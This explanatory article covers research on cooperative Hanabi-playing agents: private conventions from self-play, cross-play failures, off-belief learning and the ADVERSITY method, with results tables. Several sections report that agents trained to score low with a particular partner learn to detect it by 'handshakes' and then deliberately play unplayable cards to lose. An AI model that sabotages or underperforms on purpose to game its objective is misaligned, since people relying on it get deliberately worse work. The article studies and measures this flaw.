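# Adversarial diversity in Hanabi: training partners with different conventions to test cooperative agents

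## Hanabi, conventions, and why agents trained with themselves can fail with strangers

Adversarial diversity, or ADVERSITY, is a method for training computer players of the cooperative card game Hanabi. It starts from one trained player and produces a second that also scores well with a copy of itself, but sends and reads signals so differently that the two play badly together. Cui, Lupu and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi* to supply test partners for research on ad hoc teamwork, or cooperation with unfamiliar teammates without any prior agreement. Strong players usually learn by practising with copies of themselves, which can produce players that nobody else understands. Other researchers had measured this problem before ADVERSITY, and recent work has changed the understanding of when it arises.

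### The game and its conventions

The Hanabi deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards and can see their partner's hand but not their own. Together they try to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5.

On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. To give a hint, the player uses one of eight shared tokens, names a colour or a rank, and points out every matching card in the partner's hand. Discarding a card or completing a stack returns a token. If a player plays a card that does not come next on its stack, the team loses one of its three lives. A team that loses all three lives scores 0. Otherwise, it scores one point for each card on the stacks, up to 25.

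*The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) counts at most 27 hints in a game: eight from the starting tokens, 15 from discards and four from finished stacks. That is too few to tell players both the colour and the rank of all 25 cards they need to play, so good teams give their moves extra meaning. A convention is a shared, unstated rule about what an action signals. In an example from *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021), two players reveal a card's colour only when the card is playable. A player told "green" then knows from the rules that the card is green, and only from the convention that it is safe to play.

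Skilled human players rely heavily on conventions. In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) analyzed 425 games from an online platform whose community teaches a system of conventions. For each card played, they computed the exact probability of failure given the hints received and the cards in view. The plays failed 26 percentage points less often than these probabilities implied. The margin was under 2 points for agents trained to read hints literally with off-belief learning, a method designed to suppress private signals. The margin is an imperfect measure of convention use, because a partner who simply prefers to hint playable cards also produces one.

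### How self-play makes a private code

In self-play, an agent trains or plays with copies of itself as teammates. Researchers usually repeat the training several times with the same algorithm, using a different random starting point for each run, or seed. Cross-play measures the score of a team of agents that did not train together. Cui and colleagues call cross-play between different seeds of one algorithm intra-algorithm cross-play. A high score means that the algorithm reliably arrives at the same conventions.

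Agents from two runs of the same program can misinterpret each other's moves because of accidents early in training. At that stage an agent's moves are close to random, but it happens to take action X a little more often when its partner holds a playable card, and action Y a little more often when the partner does not. Neither action has to reveal anything about the card itself.

Suppose, for example, that a given card is playable one time in three, and that the agent takes X 60 per cent of the time when the card is playable and 40 per cent of the time when it isn't. By Bayes' rule, a partner who sees X should raise its estimate that the card is playable from 33 to 43 per cent. The partner is a copy with the same training history, so it can pick up this correlation and play the card more often after X. Those plays succeed more often than plays after Y. The reward strengthens both the partner's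 response and the agent's habit, so the bias grows. Once the agent takes X 90 per cent of the time when the card is playable and 10 per cent of the time when it isn't, a partner who sees X can be 82 per cent sure that the card is playable.

Suppose the receiver is now paired with a player from another run, where chance produced the opposite convention. This player takes X in 10 per cent of the cases where the card is playable and 90 per cent of the cases where it isn't. After seeing X, the receiver still acts as though the card were 82 per cent likely to be playable, but the true probability is 5 per cent.

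The training target contains the flaw. After a move at time *t*, self-play adjusts the agent's estimate of that move's value towards

*r*ₜ + γ*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ²*V*(history at *t* + 2),

where *r*ₜ is the reward for the agent's own move, *r*ₜ₊₁ the reward for its partner's reply, *V* the return that the agent expects from there on, and γ a discount on later rewards. The same policy (the rule that maps what an agent has seen to what it does) fills both seats in the past, the present and the future. Nothing in the sum penalises a signal that only this policy can read.

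Hanabi has many equivalent conventions because its colours are interchangeable. Swapping red and blue throughout leaves the game unchanged, so "red means play your newest card" is no better than "blue means play your newest card". Settling on one of several equivalent conventions is called symmetry breaking. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with a game with ten levers. Two strangers each pull one, and they score the lever's value only if they choose the same lever. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. An agent trained by self-play settles on one of the nine and scores 1 when paired with itself. When paired with a stranger trained the same way, it matches one time in nine and scores 0.11 on average. Both would do better with the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one they can single out without talking.

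A signalling game that Hu and colleagues devised in 2021 adds communication to this. The payoffs here come from a later version in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025). A Dec-POMDP is a cooperative game in which each player sees only part of the situation. Alice sees an animal, a cat or a dog with equal probability, and Bob does not. Alice can send the signal "on" or "off", give up 3 points to show Bob the animal, or bail out for 1 point. Unless she bails out, Bob either guesses the animal, for 10 points if he is right and −10 if he is wrong, or bails out for 1 point.

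| Alice and Bob | Score |
|---|---|
| Both use "on" for cat, "off" for dog | 10 |
| Both use "on" for dog, "off" for cat | 10 |
| One uses each code | −10 |
| Alice reveals the animal and Bob names it | 7 |

In a large population split evenly between the two codes, a random pairing earns 0 on average. Revealing earns 7 with any partner that names the animal it sees. The case in the third row of the table never occurs in self-play, so agents trained that way choose a code, which earns them 10, over revealing, which earns 7. When Hu and colleagues ran ten self-play seeds on their original version, where revealing took 5 points off the score, about half of the pairings earned 10 and the rest earned −10.

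### The first Hanabi measurements

Bard and colleagues tested the ten best of 50 independently trained two-player agents. Each scored 20 or more with a copy of itself, but scores dropped sharply in mixed pairs, and some agents scored essentially zero with every other partner. In *A Cooperative Benchmark*, a post announcing the work, Bellemare described the fall as "from near-perfect to near-zero", which fits the worst pairs better than the whole set. The agents' conventions help explain the failures. One agent used colour hints to tell its partner that the fourth card was safe to discard, while another used the choice of colour to indicate which card to play.

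A second learning algorithm in the same study, Rainbow, was an exception. It also trained through self-play, but it arrived at nearly identical strategies in every run. Bard and colleagues suspected that its memory, which reached back only one action, left few conventions to choose from, and that heavy random exploration at the start gave every run a similar beginning.

A year later Hu and colleagues used the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), then the strongest learning method for Hanabi. Twelve SAD agents averaged 23.97 points when playing with copies of themselves and 2.52 when playing with each other. In one pair, an agent hinted the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner read the hint as "play your second card".

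The remedy they proposed, Other-Play, gives each seat its own random relabelling of the colours during training. It replaces the self-play score *J*(π¹, π²) with the average of *J*(π¹, φ(π²)) over all relabellings φ. A code that depends on a specific colour, such as red, then fails during training, so the agent can learn to avoid it. The cross-play score rose to 15.32, and to 22.07 with an auxiliary task of predicting whether a card is playable or discardable.

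The auxiliary task alone, without relabelling, raised the cross-play score from 2.52 to 17.65. The twelve agents differed in network architecture as well as random seed, so the 2.52 does not isolate the effect of the seed. Hu and colleagues also report a published self-play agent that scored 20.99 with partners that differed from it only in seed, though they had picked that agent for its high cross-play. All these agents scored about 24 with themselves, so a self-play score of 24 was compatible with anything from near-total failure to fairly good teamwork with agents from other training runs.

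### The effect of the entropy coefficient

Forkel and colleagues, in work they revised in 2026, traced much of this variation to a single setting, the entropy coefficient. They used independent PPO, a standard algorithm that improves each agent's policy in small steps and treats the partner as part of the environment. Like many such algorithms, it includes a bonus for randomness. The bonus is the entropy of the agent's choice, −Σ π(*a*) log π(*a*), where π(*a*) is the probability of action *a*. Entropy is zero when one action is certain and highest when all actions are equally likely. The entropy coefficient, α, sets the bonus's weight relative to the game's reward.

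These are the average Hanabi scores that Forkel and colleagues obtained:

| Players | Entropy coefficient | With itself | Across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 24.51 | 15.45 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 24.76 | 3.57 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 24.59 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 24.09 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

The agents in every row were trained with ordinary self-play. In four-player games, teams whose members came from different runs almost always lost all their lives. With one coefficient five times as large, such teams lost almost nothing, though self-play scores fell by a quarter of a point. Whether self-play produces brittle agents therefore depends on the training settings.

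Loosely, the reward in the cat/dog game has two peaks, one for each code, and training climbs whichever happens to be nearer. Randomness helps because entropy has a single peak, at uniformly random play, and with enough weight on entropy the two peaks merge into one. In the feedback loop above, the pull towards randomness shrinks a small accidental bias faster than the partner's response can reward it.

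Forkel and colleagues prove that above some finite value of α, training has exactly one resting point, wherever it starts. Relabelling a game's symmetric parts turns any resting point into a resting point, so if there is only one, relabelling must leave it unchanged. The policy at that point therefore cannot favor one code over its mirror image. The proof assumes a policy stored as a table and exact gradients. Hanabi needs neural networks and sampled games, so the evidence for Hanabi comes from scores rather than the proof.

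A policy with that much randomness plays poorly, so the last step of the recipe, after training, is to have the agent always take its most probable action. This works because, once training has converged, the logarithm of each action's probability equals the action's expected return divided by α, up to a constant. The most probable action is therefore the one with the highest expected return, given how the partner played during training.

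The method can fail to meet that last condition. If revealing the animal loses 8 points instead of 3, it is still the best policy that avoids a private code, since 10 − 8 = 2 beats the 1 point for bailing out. But Alice has to learn this while Bob is playing half at random. At α = 8.3, a value that worked when revealing lost 3 points, the formula implies that Bob names the revealed animal about 70 per cent of the time, names the wrong one 6 per cent of the time and otherwise bails out. His reply is then worth about 6.6 points, which is enough to make revealing better than bailing out when it loses 3 points, but not when it loses 8. So Alice learns to bail out, and choosing her most probable action afterwards makes her do so every time. With less entropy, she and Bob fall back on a private code.

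Something similar seems to happen in Yokai, a cooperative game that researchers recently proposed as an alternative test to Hanabi. The gap between self-play and cross-play closed only at coefficients so high that the agents could no longer learn to play effectively. In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) argue that suppressing arbitrary conventions is not always enough. They give the example of a game in which two players must pick the same one of five cards. Without arbitrary preferences, the players have no reason to choose any particular card, but they still need a way to agree on one. The method Benintendi and colleagues propose shows each agent which part of the scene its partner's network is weighting most, so that the two can converge on a card during the game.

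Even within Hanabi, other settings matter besides entropy. Independent PPO also trains a critic, a network that predicts future rewards, and a second parameter sets how much learning relies on those predictions instead of the actual rewards. A critic with lopsided errors can lead the agent to break symmetries. At the supposedly safe entropy coefficient of 0.05, relying more on the critic lowered the two-player cross-play score to 7.94, while the self-play score stayed at 24.43.

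The two-player figure of 15.45 is also uncertain, because another four seeds averaged 22.78 across runs in a separate sweep with the same coefficient and the same reliance on the critic. The low-entropy results for three, four and five players are much less uncertain.

### What agreement between seeds leaves open

A drop in cross-play score shows that the partners relied on some convention, as Fukushima and Puphal point out, but not which one. A high score between seeds is just as easy to overinterpret. It shows that one algorithm repeatedly arrives at compatible play, which may only reflect that algorithm's tendency to settle on certain conventions.

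In Hanabi, Other-Play agents trained from different seeds consistently learn the same convention, using rank hints to tell a partner to play a card. In the 2021 tests by Hu and colleagues, these agents scored 21.77 when paired across seeds. They scored 4.05 with an agent whose training had included extra reward for colour hints, and 8.55 with an agent trained to imitate human games. The self-play agent that had scored 20.99 across seeds averaged 9.15 with 20 members of a board game club, under a scoring rule that let teams keep their points after losing all three lives.

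A narrower worry is that seeds of one program agree only because they share its code. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested this with 22 implementations of Other-Play on top of independent PPO, which differed in details such as network type, learning-rate schedule and initial weights. Eleven played too poorly with themselves to be worth pairing. Among the rest, partners from the same implementation averaged 4.89 and partners from different implementations 4.85, which is not a meaningful gap. The result is reassuring for Other-Play in Yokai, the only method and game tested, but it has no bearing on partners that learned by another method.

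Consistency of this kind also makes it harder to test cooperation with strangers. If agents trained from five different seeds all use rank hints to tell their partner to play, they amount to one test partner. Agents with different conventions give more variety, but Cui and colleagues are suspicious of that variety, because an algorithm whose conventions change from run to run tends to produce partners that nobody could reasonably be expected to understand.

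## How ADVERSITY trains a partner with different conventions

Researchers usually test how well an agent cooperates with strangers by pairing it with partners from a fixed pool, so the quality of the pool limits the quality of the test. Cui and colleagues want partners near expert level, because saving an early version of a strong agent already provides weaker ones. They also want the partners' conventions to differ as much as the game allows. The partners should still be reasonable, meaning that they don't sabotage the game or rely on arbitrary signals.

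The usual ways of filling a pool fall short of this. Handwritten players require expertise and do not scale to complex games. Changing the algorithm or its settings produces variety only by accident. Agents rewarded for acting differently from one another can easily earn that reward through differences that don't matter. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) gives an example from Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. Two teams can divide the work in exactly the same way but walk different routes, and a cook from one team could join the other with no loss in performance.

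ADVERSITY instead measures how different two agents are by the score of a team that mixes them. It starts from a fixed agent, which Cui and colleagues call the repulser, and trains a new agent, which they call the adversary.

### Why agents learn to sabotage

Written down directly, the adversary's goal of playing well with itself and badly with the repulser is to maximise

(1 − λ) *J*(π, π) − λ *J*(π, μ),

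where π is the adversary, μ the repulser, *J* the average score of a pair, and λ the weight on incompatibility. Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul, in *Generating Diverse Cooperative Agents by Learning Incompatible Policies*, trained a group of agents on a goal of this kind. Their method trains the whole group at once, which can make learning unstable, according to *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025).

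Cui and colleagues' baseline was a simpler version with one fixed repulser, which they called self-play worst response (SPWR). In a quarter of its training games, the agent plays with the repulser and all rewards change sign. In the rest, it plays with a copy of itself for the normal rewards.

Because the partner stays the same for the whole game, the agent can find out early who it is playing with and lose on purpose if its partner is the repulser. This is easy in Hanabi, where an agent can play cards it knows are unplayable until the team loses its three lives and scores 0. The low score is then not evidence of different conventions, since two agents with identical hinting systems could get it too.

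Sarkar and colleagues call the identifying move a handshake. In Overcooked, a cook might begin by putting a plate down in an odd place. A copy of the cook would pick it up, so if the plate stays there, the cook stops cooperating. This barely lowers the self-play score, because the cook sabotages the game only in situations that never arise in self-play.

The same thing happened in Balance Beam, a small game in which two players on a line of five spaces earn points by landing on the same space. An agent trained on the direct goal stepped off the line, for a large penalty, in 16 per cent of its games with the agent it was meant to differ from. When playing with itself, it averaged 1.62 points out of a possible 2, which suggests that it was also using moves for handshakes.

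A short calculation, with invented numbers, shows when sabotage starts to pay. Let *p* be the probability that the partner is the repulser, given everything the agent has seen. A move that changes the score by *r* with either partner is worth

(1 − *p*)*r* − *pr* = (1 − 2*p*)*r*.

At the start of the game, the probability *p* that the partner is the repulser is 0.25, so throwing away a point lowers the agent's expected reward by 0.5. Suppose the partner then makes a move that the repulser would make 60 per cent of the time and the copy 5 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, *p* rises to 0.8, and throwing away a point now raises the expected reward by 0.6. Sabotage increases the expected reward whenever *p* is above 0.5, and a single revealing move can be enough to raise *p* above that threshold.

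ADVERSITY uses techniques from off-belief learning to keep this probability at λ on every turn, whatever has happened in the game.

### Off-belief learning

Hu and colleagues developed off-belief learning (OBL) to suppress private codes. It trains a new policy, π₁, to do as well as possible assuming that a fixed policy, π₀, took all past actions and that π₁ will take all future ones.

A belief model applies the assumption about the past when it estimates the hidden cards from what a player has seen. By Bayes' rule, the weight of each possible hand depends on how likely the deck was to produce it, whether it fits the hints, and how likely π₀ was to take the observed actions if the player held that hand. Hu and colleagues start with a π₀ that acts at random, so its actions are equally likely whatever the player holds, and the last factor cancels out. The result is the grounded belief, which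 uses only verifiable information.

In the earlier example of a private code, action X raised the estimated probability that a card was playable from 33 to 82 per cent, but under the grounded belief it stays at 33 per cent. A hint of "green" is still informative, because it rules out every hand in which the hinted card has another colour.

Calculating these probabilities exactly would take too long, so a neural network approximates them. The training procedure comes from *Learned Belief Search* (2021). A fixed policy plays a very large number of simulated games, and the network learns to predict the player's true hand from the player's history. It goes card by card from the oldest to the newest, minimising

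−Σₖ log *p*(*h*ₖ | history, *h*₁, …, *h*ₖ₋₁),

where *h*ₖ is the *k*th card in the hand.

OBL uses the belief model on every turn of training. The player whose turn it is chooses an action from what it has seen in the real game. The program then draws a substitute hand from the belief model, puts it into a copy of the game and applies the same action there. This is possible because the player cannot see its own cards, so both games look the same to it. The partner does see the substitute hand, and replies to it using the current policy. Hu and colleagues call this simulated exchange a fictitious transition. The learning target is

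*r*′ₜ + γ*r*′ₜ₊₁ + γ²*V*(simulated history at *t* + 2).

OBL's target has the same form as the self-play target, but the primes mark rewards from the simulated game. OBL ignores the rewards of the real game, which continues with the chosen action and only supplies histories to learn from.

Redrawing a player's hand breaks the feedback loop behind private codes. When a player acts after seeing X, the program redraws that player's hand, and the card is playable in only a third of the redrawn hands. Playing it after X therefore scores no better than playing it after Y. The receiver never learns the code, so the sender gains nothing by using it.

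The same thing happens in the cat/dog game. Bob treats "on" and "off" as random noise, so he expects a guess to score 0 on average and bails out for 1 point. Alice therefore does better by revealing the animal, which scores 7. In Hu and colleagues' original version, where revealing the animal deducted 5 points, agents from ten OBL runs revealed it and scored 5, both with themselves and with each other.

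Hu and colleagues prove that OBL has a single solution for any given π₀, provided the agent chooses its actions with a fixed degree of randomness. The belief model does not change as the policy trains, so one can work out the solution backwards from the end of the game. The best choice on each turn depends only on later choices, which are already settled. This argument fails in self-play because the policy and the meaning of actions depend on each other.

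The drawback of the grounded belief is that a player can't infer anything from its partner's decision to give one hint rather than another. In Hanabi, both the colour and the rank were known for more than 60 per cent of the cards the resulting policy played, and it averaged 20.92 points when playing with itself.

To recover some of the lost inferences, Hu and colleagues trained a second belief model on the first policy's games and used it to train a second policy. This level 2 policy is trained to treat its partner as a level 1 player, which tends to share useful facts. By level 4, agents scored 24.10 when paired with themselves and 23.76 when paired with agents from other training runs. Conventions had returned, but independent runs had arrived at nearly the same ones, so running OBL again adds little to a pool of test partners.

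### One training step

ADVERSITY keeps the hierarchy of levels and adds a push away from the repulser. At level ℓ, the adversary's policy π_ℓ plays real games with a copy of itself. On each turn, training goes as follows:

1. The adversary looks at its history and chooses an action.
2. With probability λ, the program makes this a repulsive step and draws the adversary's hidden hand from a belief model of the repulser. Otherwise it draws the hand from the belief model of the level below, ℓ − 1. For level 1, that is the grounded belief.
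3. The program applies the action in the simulated game. The repulser replies if the step is repulsive, and a copy of π_ℓ replies if it isn't.
4. On a repulsive step, the program reverses the sign of both rewards.
5. The real game continues with the action from step 1, and the program makes a new random draw on the next turn.

The target for an ordinary step is the OBL target, with *V*_diff in place of *V*. For a repulsive step it is

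−*r*′ₜ − γ*r*′ₜ₊₁ + γ²*V*_diff(simulated history at *t* + 2).

The last term keeps its plus sign because *V*_diff already allows for a mixture of ordinary and repulsive steps later in the game. Averaging over the random draw gives what Cui and colleagues call the difference Q-value, the quantity that the adversary learns to maximise:

*Q*_diff(history, *a*) = (1 − λ) E[*r*′ₜ + γ*r*′ₜ₊₁ + γ²*V*_diff] + λ E[−*r*′ₜ − γ*r*′ₜ₊₁ + γ²*V*_diff].

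The first average, E, uses hands from the belief model of level ℓ − 1 and replies from π_ℓ. The second uses hands from the repulser's belief model and replies from the repulser. *V*_diff is the average of *Q*_diff over the actions that π_ℓ might take.

The adversary chooses its action before the draw, and the draw does not depend on the history. An unfamiliar history is therefore as likely as a familiar one to be followed by an ordinary step, so the adversary cannot use a handshake to predict the sign of the next reward.

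Redrawing the hand makes the history more plausible as the repulser's own play. Swapping in the repulser for a turn without changing the cards would be simpler, but the repulser would often face a history it would never have produced with those cards, and its reply might mean very little. For example, if the repulser uses colour hints to mark cards for discarding and the adversary has just received the hint "green", the substitute hand will tend to contain a green card that the team does not need.

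### What the adversary gains from each kind of action

In the following example, which is not from Cui and colleagues, λ is 0.25, γ is 1, and nothing after the partner's reply affects the score.

| Action | Effect with its copy | Effect with the repulser | Value to the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hint that both partners understand | +1 | +1 | 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 |
| A hint that only the copy understands | +1 | 0 | 0.75 |
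| A hint that the repulser misreads at the cost of a point | +1 | −1 | 0.75 + 0.25 = 1 |
| Sabotage that costs a point with either partner | −1 | −1 | −0.75 + 0.25 = −0.5 |

The adversary still gains from a hint that everyone understands, but gains more from one that the repulser cannot use. In general, an action with the same effect *r* under either partner is worth

(1 − λ)*r* − λ*r* = (1 − 2λ)*r*.

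This is the earlier formula with *p* fixed at λ. As long as λ is below 0.5, the value has the same sign as *r*, so equally harmful sabotage is not rewarded. An example is playing a card that the hints have already shown to be useless, because the card is useless in every hand that fits those hints.

The protection covers only harm that falls equally on both partners. An action that loses *c* points with the copy and *d* points with the repulser is worth −0.75*c* + 0.25*d*, which is positive when *d* is more than three times *c*. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues later built a counterexample around such an action in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025). So the argument rules out the crude sabotage that spoils the direct approach, but an agent can still sometimes gain by losing a few points with its copy in order to lose many more with the repulser.

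### How a new convention forms and survives

The push also affects how the adversary interprets hints. Suppose the repulser uses rank hints to mark playable cards, and a level 1 adversary has just received a hint about one card. Based only on the literal meaning of the hint, the card is 50 per cent likely to be playable, whether the hint gives rank or colour. Under the repulser's belief model, the probability is 90 per cent after a rank hint and 20 per cent after a colour hint.

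If a successful play is worth one point and losing a life carries no penalty, playing the card is worth 0.75 × 0.5 − 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.15 after a rank hint and 0.75 × 0.5 − 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.325 after a colour hint. These numbers are also invented, but they show how the repulser breaks the tie. The adversary becomes more likely to play cards after colour hints, which gives its copy an incentive to use colour hints for playable cards.

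At level 2, the belief model comes from games in which this has already started to happen. A colour hint is now evidence that the card is playable, so acting on it is worthwhile even without the incentive from the repulser.

This is why Cui and colleagues can remove the push as training goes on. They use seven levels, with λ set to 0.25, 0.17, 0.09, 0.01, 0, 0 and 0. The last three are plain OBL, with no penalty for cooperating with the repulser and no reward for sabotage. These later levels make the adversary stronger, since the level 1 agent can use little beyond the literal content of hints. Cui and colleagues evaluate the level 7 agent.

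The equations don't guarantee that level 7 will still be incompatible with the repulser. That depends on conventions carrying over from each level to the next through the belief model. In the experiments they did carry over, and the final agents scored poorly with their repulsers.

### What the method requires

ADVERSITY inherits from OBL the requirements that players take turns and that everyone see each action. Turns matter because when both players choose at once, as in the ten-lever game, there are no earlier actions to reinterpret. OBL is then the same as self-play and may settle on any of the nine equal levers. Hu and colleagues point out that such a game can be made turn-based by having the players move in order and hiding the first move from the second player. However, the choice of order may change the policy that OBL finds.

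ADVERSITY also needs a game with hidden information. Sarkar and colleagues note that it would not work in a fully visible game like Overcooked, which has no hidden state to redraw. The training program also needs a simulator that it can set to any hand the belief model produces.

The belief models are a likely weak point. A network trained on one policy's games can become unreliable when it is applied to another's. Cui, Hu and colleagues studied this problem in *Off-Team Learning* (2022) using OBL, where each belief model is trained on games from one level and then applied to games played by the next. They used a two-life version of Hanabi to make the mismatch worse. In their hardest setting, an ordinary belief model produced a hand consistent with the known facts on only about 83 per cent of turns.

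Inaccurate beliefs may be a bigger problem for ADVERSITY than for OBL, because the repulser's belief model has to interpret the adversary's games, which become less like the repulser's own as training succeeds. Cui and colleagues draw ten hands at a time from the model and use the first that is consistent with the known cards. If none is, they discard the simulated step, which happened on less than 1 per cent of steps. This check removes impossible hands but doesn't test whether the possible ones appear with the right probabilities.

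The first limitation Cui and colleagues list is the amount of compute ADVERSITY needs. Training one policy takes three million gradient steps, with 6,400 games running in parallel. An adversary needs seven such policies, plus a belief model for each level to build on and another belief model for the repulser. Their hardware could not run all seven levels at once, so they trained the first four together and then the other three. In principle, one could build a large pool of partners by training adversaries to earlier adversaries, but each new partner would need its own seven levels.

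## The Hanabi experiment and what it measured

Cui and colleagues tested ADVERSITY on two-player Hanabi with four repulsers. Against each repulser, they trained three adversaries with ADVERSITY and three agents with the baseline, SPWR, for a total of 24 new agents. SPWR rewards an agent partly for scoring low in whole games with the repulser.

### The four repulsers

Three of the repulsers follow methods that Hu and colleagues used in 2021 to make unfamiliar partners for OBL agents. Rank Bot is an Other-Play agent. If the red 1 and red 2 are already on the table and its partner has just drawn the red 3, Rank Bot hints "3" to get the card played.

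Color Bot hints "red" in the same position. Only one of the 12 original Other-Play runs had ended up with this style. To produce it reliably, Hu and colleagues gave the agent a bonus reward for every colour hint during the first half of training and removed it for the second half. They warn that the bonus also led to some arbitrary conventions.

Clone Bot is a network trained on 240,954 two-player games from the website Board Game Arena to predict human players' moves. It uses both colour and rank hints, depending on the situation. It is the weakest of the four repulsers, scoring 20.77 with a copy of itself, while the others score above 24. The fourth repulser is a level 5 OBL agent.

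These four agents represent fewer than four separate styles. Color Bot and OBL score 22.52 as a team, so their conventions are highly compatible. Rank Bot and Color Bot score only 4.77 together, so the set contained an incompatible pair before any adversary was trained.

SPWR used the same network architecture and learning settings as ADVERSITY, with λ fixed at 0.25. It differs from Charakorn and colleagues' method in using a single fixed repulser and omitting their reward for variety within each agent's own behaviour, so its results do not measure how well their method performs. However, Charakorn and colleagues acknowledge that their agents have an incentive to "act adversarially" towards agents that behave differently.

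### Scores with copies, repulsers and other seeds

The table gives the average scores for each group of three agents. "Across seeds" is intra-algorithm cross-play between agents trained against the same repulser.

| Repulser | Method | With itself | With the repulser | Across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank Bot | SPWR | 23.86 | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| Rank Bot | ADVERSITY | 24.22 | 1.94 | 24.09 |
| Color Bot | SPWR | 23.90 | 0.01 | 1.36 |
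| Color Bot | ADVERSITY | 24.03 | 2.98 | 10.93 |
| Clone Bot | SPWR | 23.90 | 0.00 | 6.22 |
| Clone Bot | ADVERSITY | 23.94 | 7.48 | 21.38 |
| OBL | SPWR | 23.82 | 0.00 | 3.39 |
| OBL | ADVERSITY | 24.11 | 9.07 | 8.33 |

Both methods produced agents that play very well with copies of themselves. SPWR is the better method if judged only by the score with the repulser, since its agents score almost exactly zero. The case for ADVERSITY depends on what causes the low scores.

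ADVERSITY succeeded most clearly with Rank Bot. The adversaries from all three runs scored about 2 with Rank Bot and 24.09 with each other, so they had learned practically the same conventions. To identify these conventions, Cui and colleagues recorded how likely each action was to follow each action by the partner. The adversaries consistently used colour hints to mark playable cards, although they were given no reward for colour hints, and they scored about 20 with Color Bot.

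A team that loses all three lives scores 0, however many cards it has stacked, so an average of 1.94 does not mean that the team usually stacked two cards. For example, a mixed team that scored 18 whenever it survived would average about 2 if it lost all its lives in 89 per cent of games. A few misread hints per game can therefore make partners look totally incompatible.

The low scores between SPWR seeds are also ambiguous. Cui and colleagues take them as a sign that SPWR finds different conventions in every run, and the recorded responses to each action vary greatly between its seeds. But an agent from another seed doesn't know the handshake either, so an SPWR agent may sabotage the game with that partner as it would with the repulser. In that case, the low score would be weak evidence of different conventions.

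### Sabotage and lost lives

To count sabotage directly, Cui and colleagues looked for moves in which an agent played a card that it could tell was unplayable from the information already revealed. They ran 1,000 games for each pair and averaged over the three seeds. These are the sabotages per game:

| Partner | SPWR | ADVERSITY |
|---|---|---|
| Rank Bot, as repulser | 2.36 | 0.06 |
| Color Bot, as repulser | 1.14 | 0.10 |
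| Clone Bot, as repulser | 2.17 | 0.05 |
| OBL, as repulser | 2.04 | 0.09 |
| The three agents that were not its repulser | 1.57 | 0.05 |

Playing a third unplayable card ends the game, so an SPWR agent paired with Rank Bot lost most of the team's lives by playing cards that its own information showed were useless. The ADVERSITY figures are close to the 0.057 per game that OBL agents reach in self-play, where they result from mistakes and deliberate risks.

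The last row shows that SPWR agents also sabotage games with partners they never met in training. This makes sense because they trained with only two partners, a copy of themselves and the repulser, so they could treat anyone who did not behave like the copy as the repulser.

The lower SPWR count with Color Bot is partly an artefact of the definition of sabotage. Early in the game, a hint of "5" proves that a card is unplayable, but a hint of "green" usually doesn't, so Color Bot's partner holds fewer cards it knows are unplayable. The SPWR agents trained against Color Bot instead played cards they had no hints about. These moves were also poor, but most did not count as sabotage.

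A second measure, which does include blind plays, is how many of the three lives lost per game each agent was responsible for. SPWR agents were responsible for 2.67. ADVERSITY agents were responsible for 1.42, or about half, as one would expect if both partners were misreading each other.

An agent can lose lives without sabotaging the game, either because it misreads hints or because it misjudges a position when it has seen few like it. In *Off-Team Learning*, Cui and colleagues retrained OBL agents using 3,200 recorded games of Rank Bot or Clone Bot. The retraining still used OBL's own belief model to interpret past moves, so it made the agents more familiar with the positions without teaching them what the partner's hints meant. Afterwards, the agents ended 25 per cent fewer games with Rank Bot, and 29 per cent fewer with Clone Bot, by playing a third unplayable card. Average scores rose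 only slightly, from 14.47 to 15.66 with Rank Bot and from 16.19 to 16.64 with Clone Bot. Unfamiliar positions therefore cause some of the problems in mixed teams, and they may also partly explain a low cross-play score with an ADVERSITY partner.

An agent can score near zero without sabotaging the game. Hu and colleagues paired their 12 SAD agents with the same types of partner. These agents were trained through ordinary self-play and had no reason to lose on purpose, yet they averaged 7.29 with Rank Bot, 0.83 with Clone Bot and 0.18 with Color Bot. SPWR agents also train mostly with copies of themselves, so they probably develop private codes as well. The sabotage counts show that SPWR agents also lose deliberately, but not how low their scores would have been without sabotage. Testing an agent trained in the same way with λ set to 0 would have helped separate the effects of private codes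 and sabotage.

### How the adversaries play with other partners

A reasonable agent's score should fall gradually as its partners' conventions become less like its own. Cui and colleagues call this graceful degradation and test for it by pairing each agent with many others for 2,000 games per pair. The next table gives the scores of all 12 ADVERSITY agents with the four repulsers. Each cell lists the three seeds' scores in the same order.

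| Trained against | With Rank Bot | With Color Bot | With Clone Bot | With OBL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank Bot | 2.2, 1.6, 2.1 | 19.8, 20.4, 19.8 | 9.8, 10.4, 10.1 | 20.4, 20.1, 20.2 |
| Color Bot | 9.2, 8.0, 3.2 | 3.5, 4.3, 1.1 | 7.7, 5.8, 3.5 | 8.8, 11.6, 2.5 |
| Clone Bot | 6.0, 11.2, 7.5 | 2.7, 8.0, 7.1 | 4.9, 10.6, 6.9 | 9.0, 16.5, 14.5 |
| OBL | 1.1, 11.6, 3.4 | 0.4, 14.4, 4.8 | 2.2, 14.2, 4.8 | 1.7, 20.0, 5.5 |

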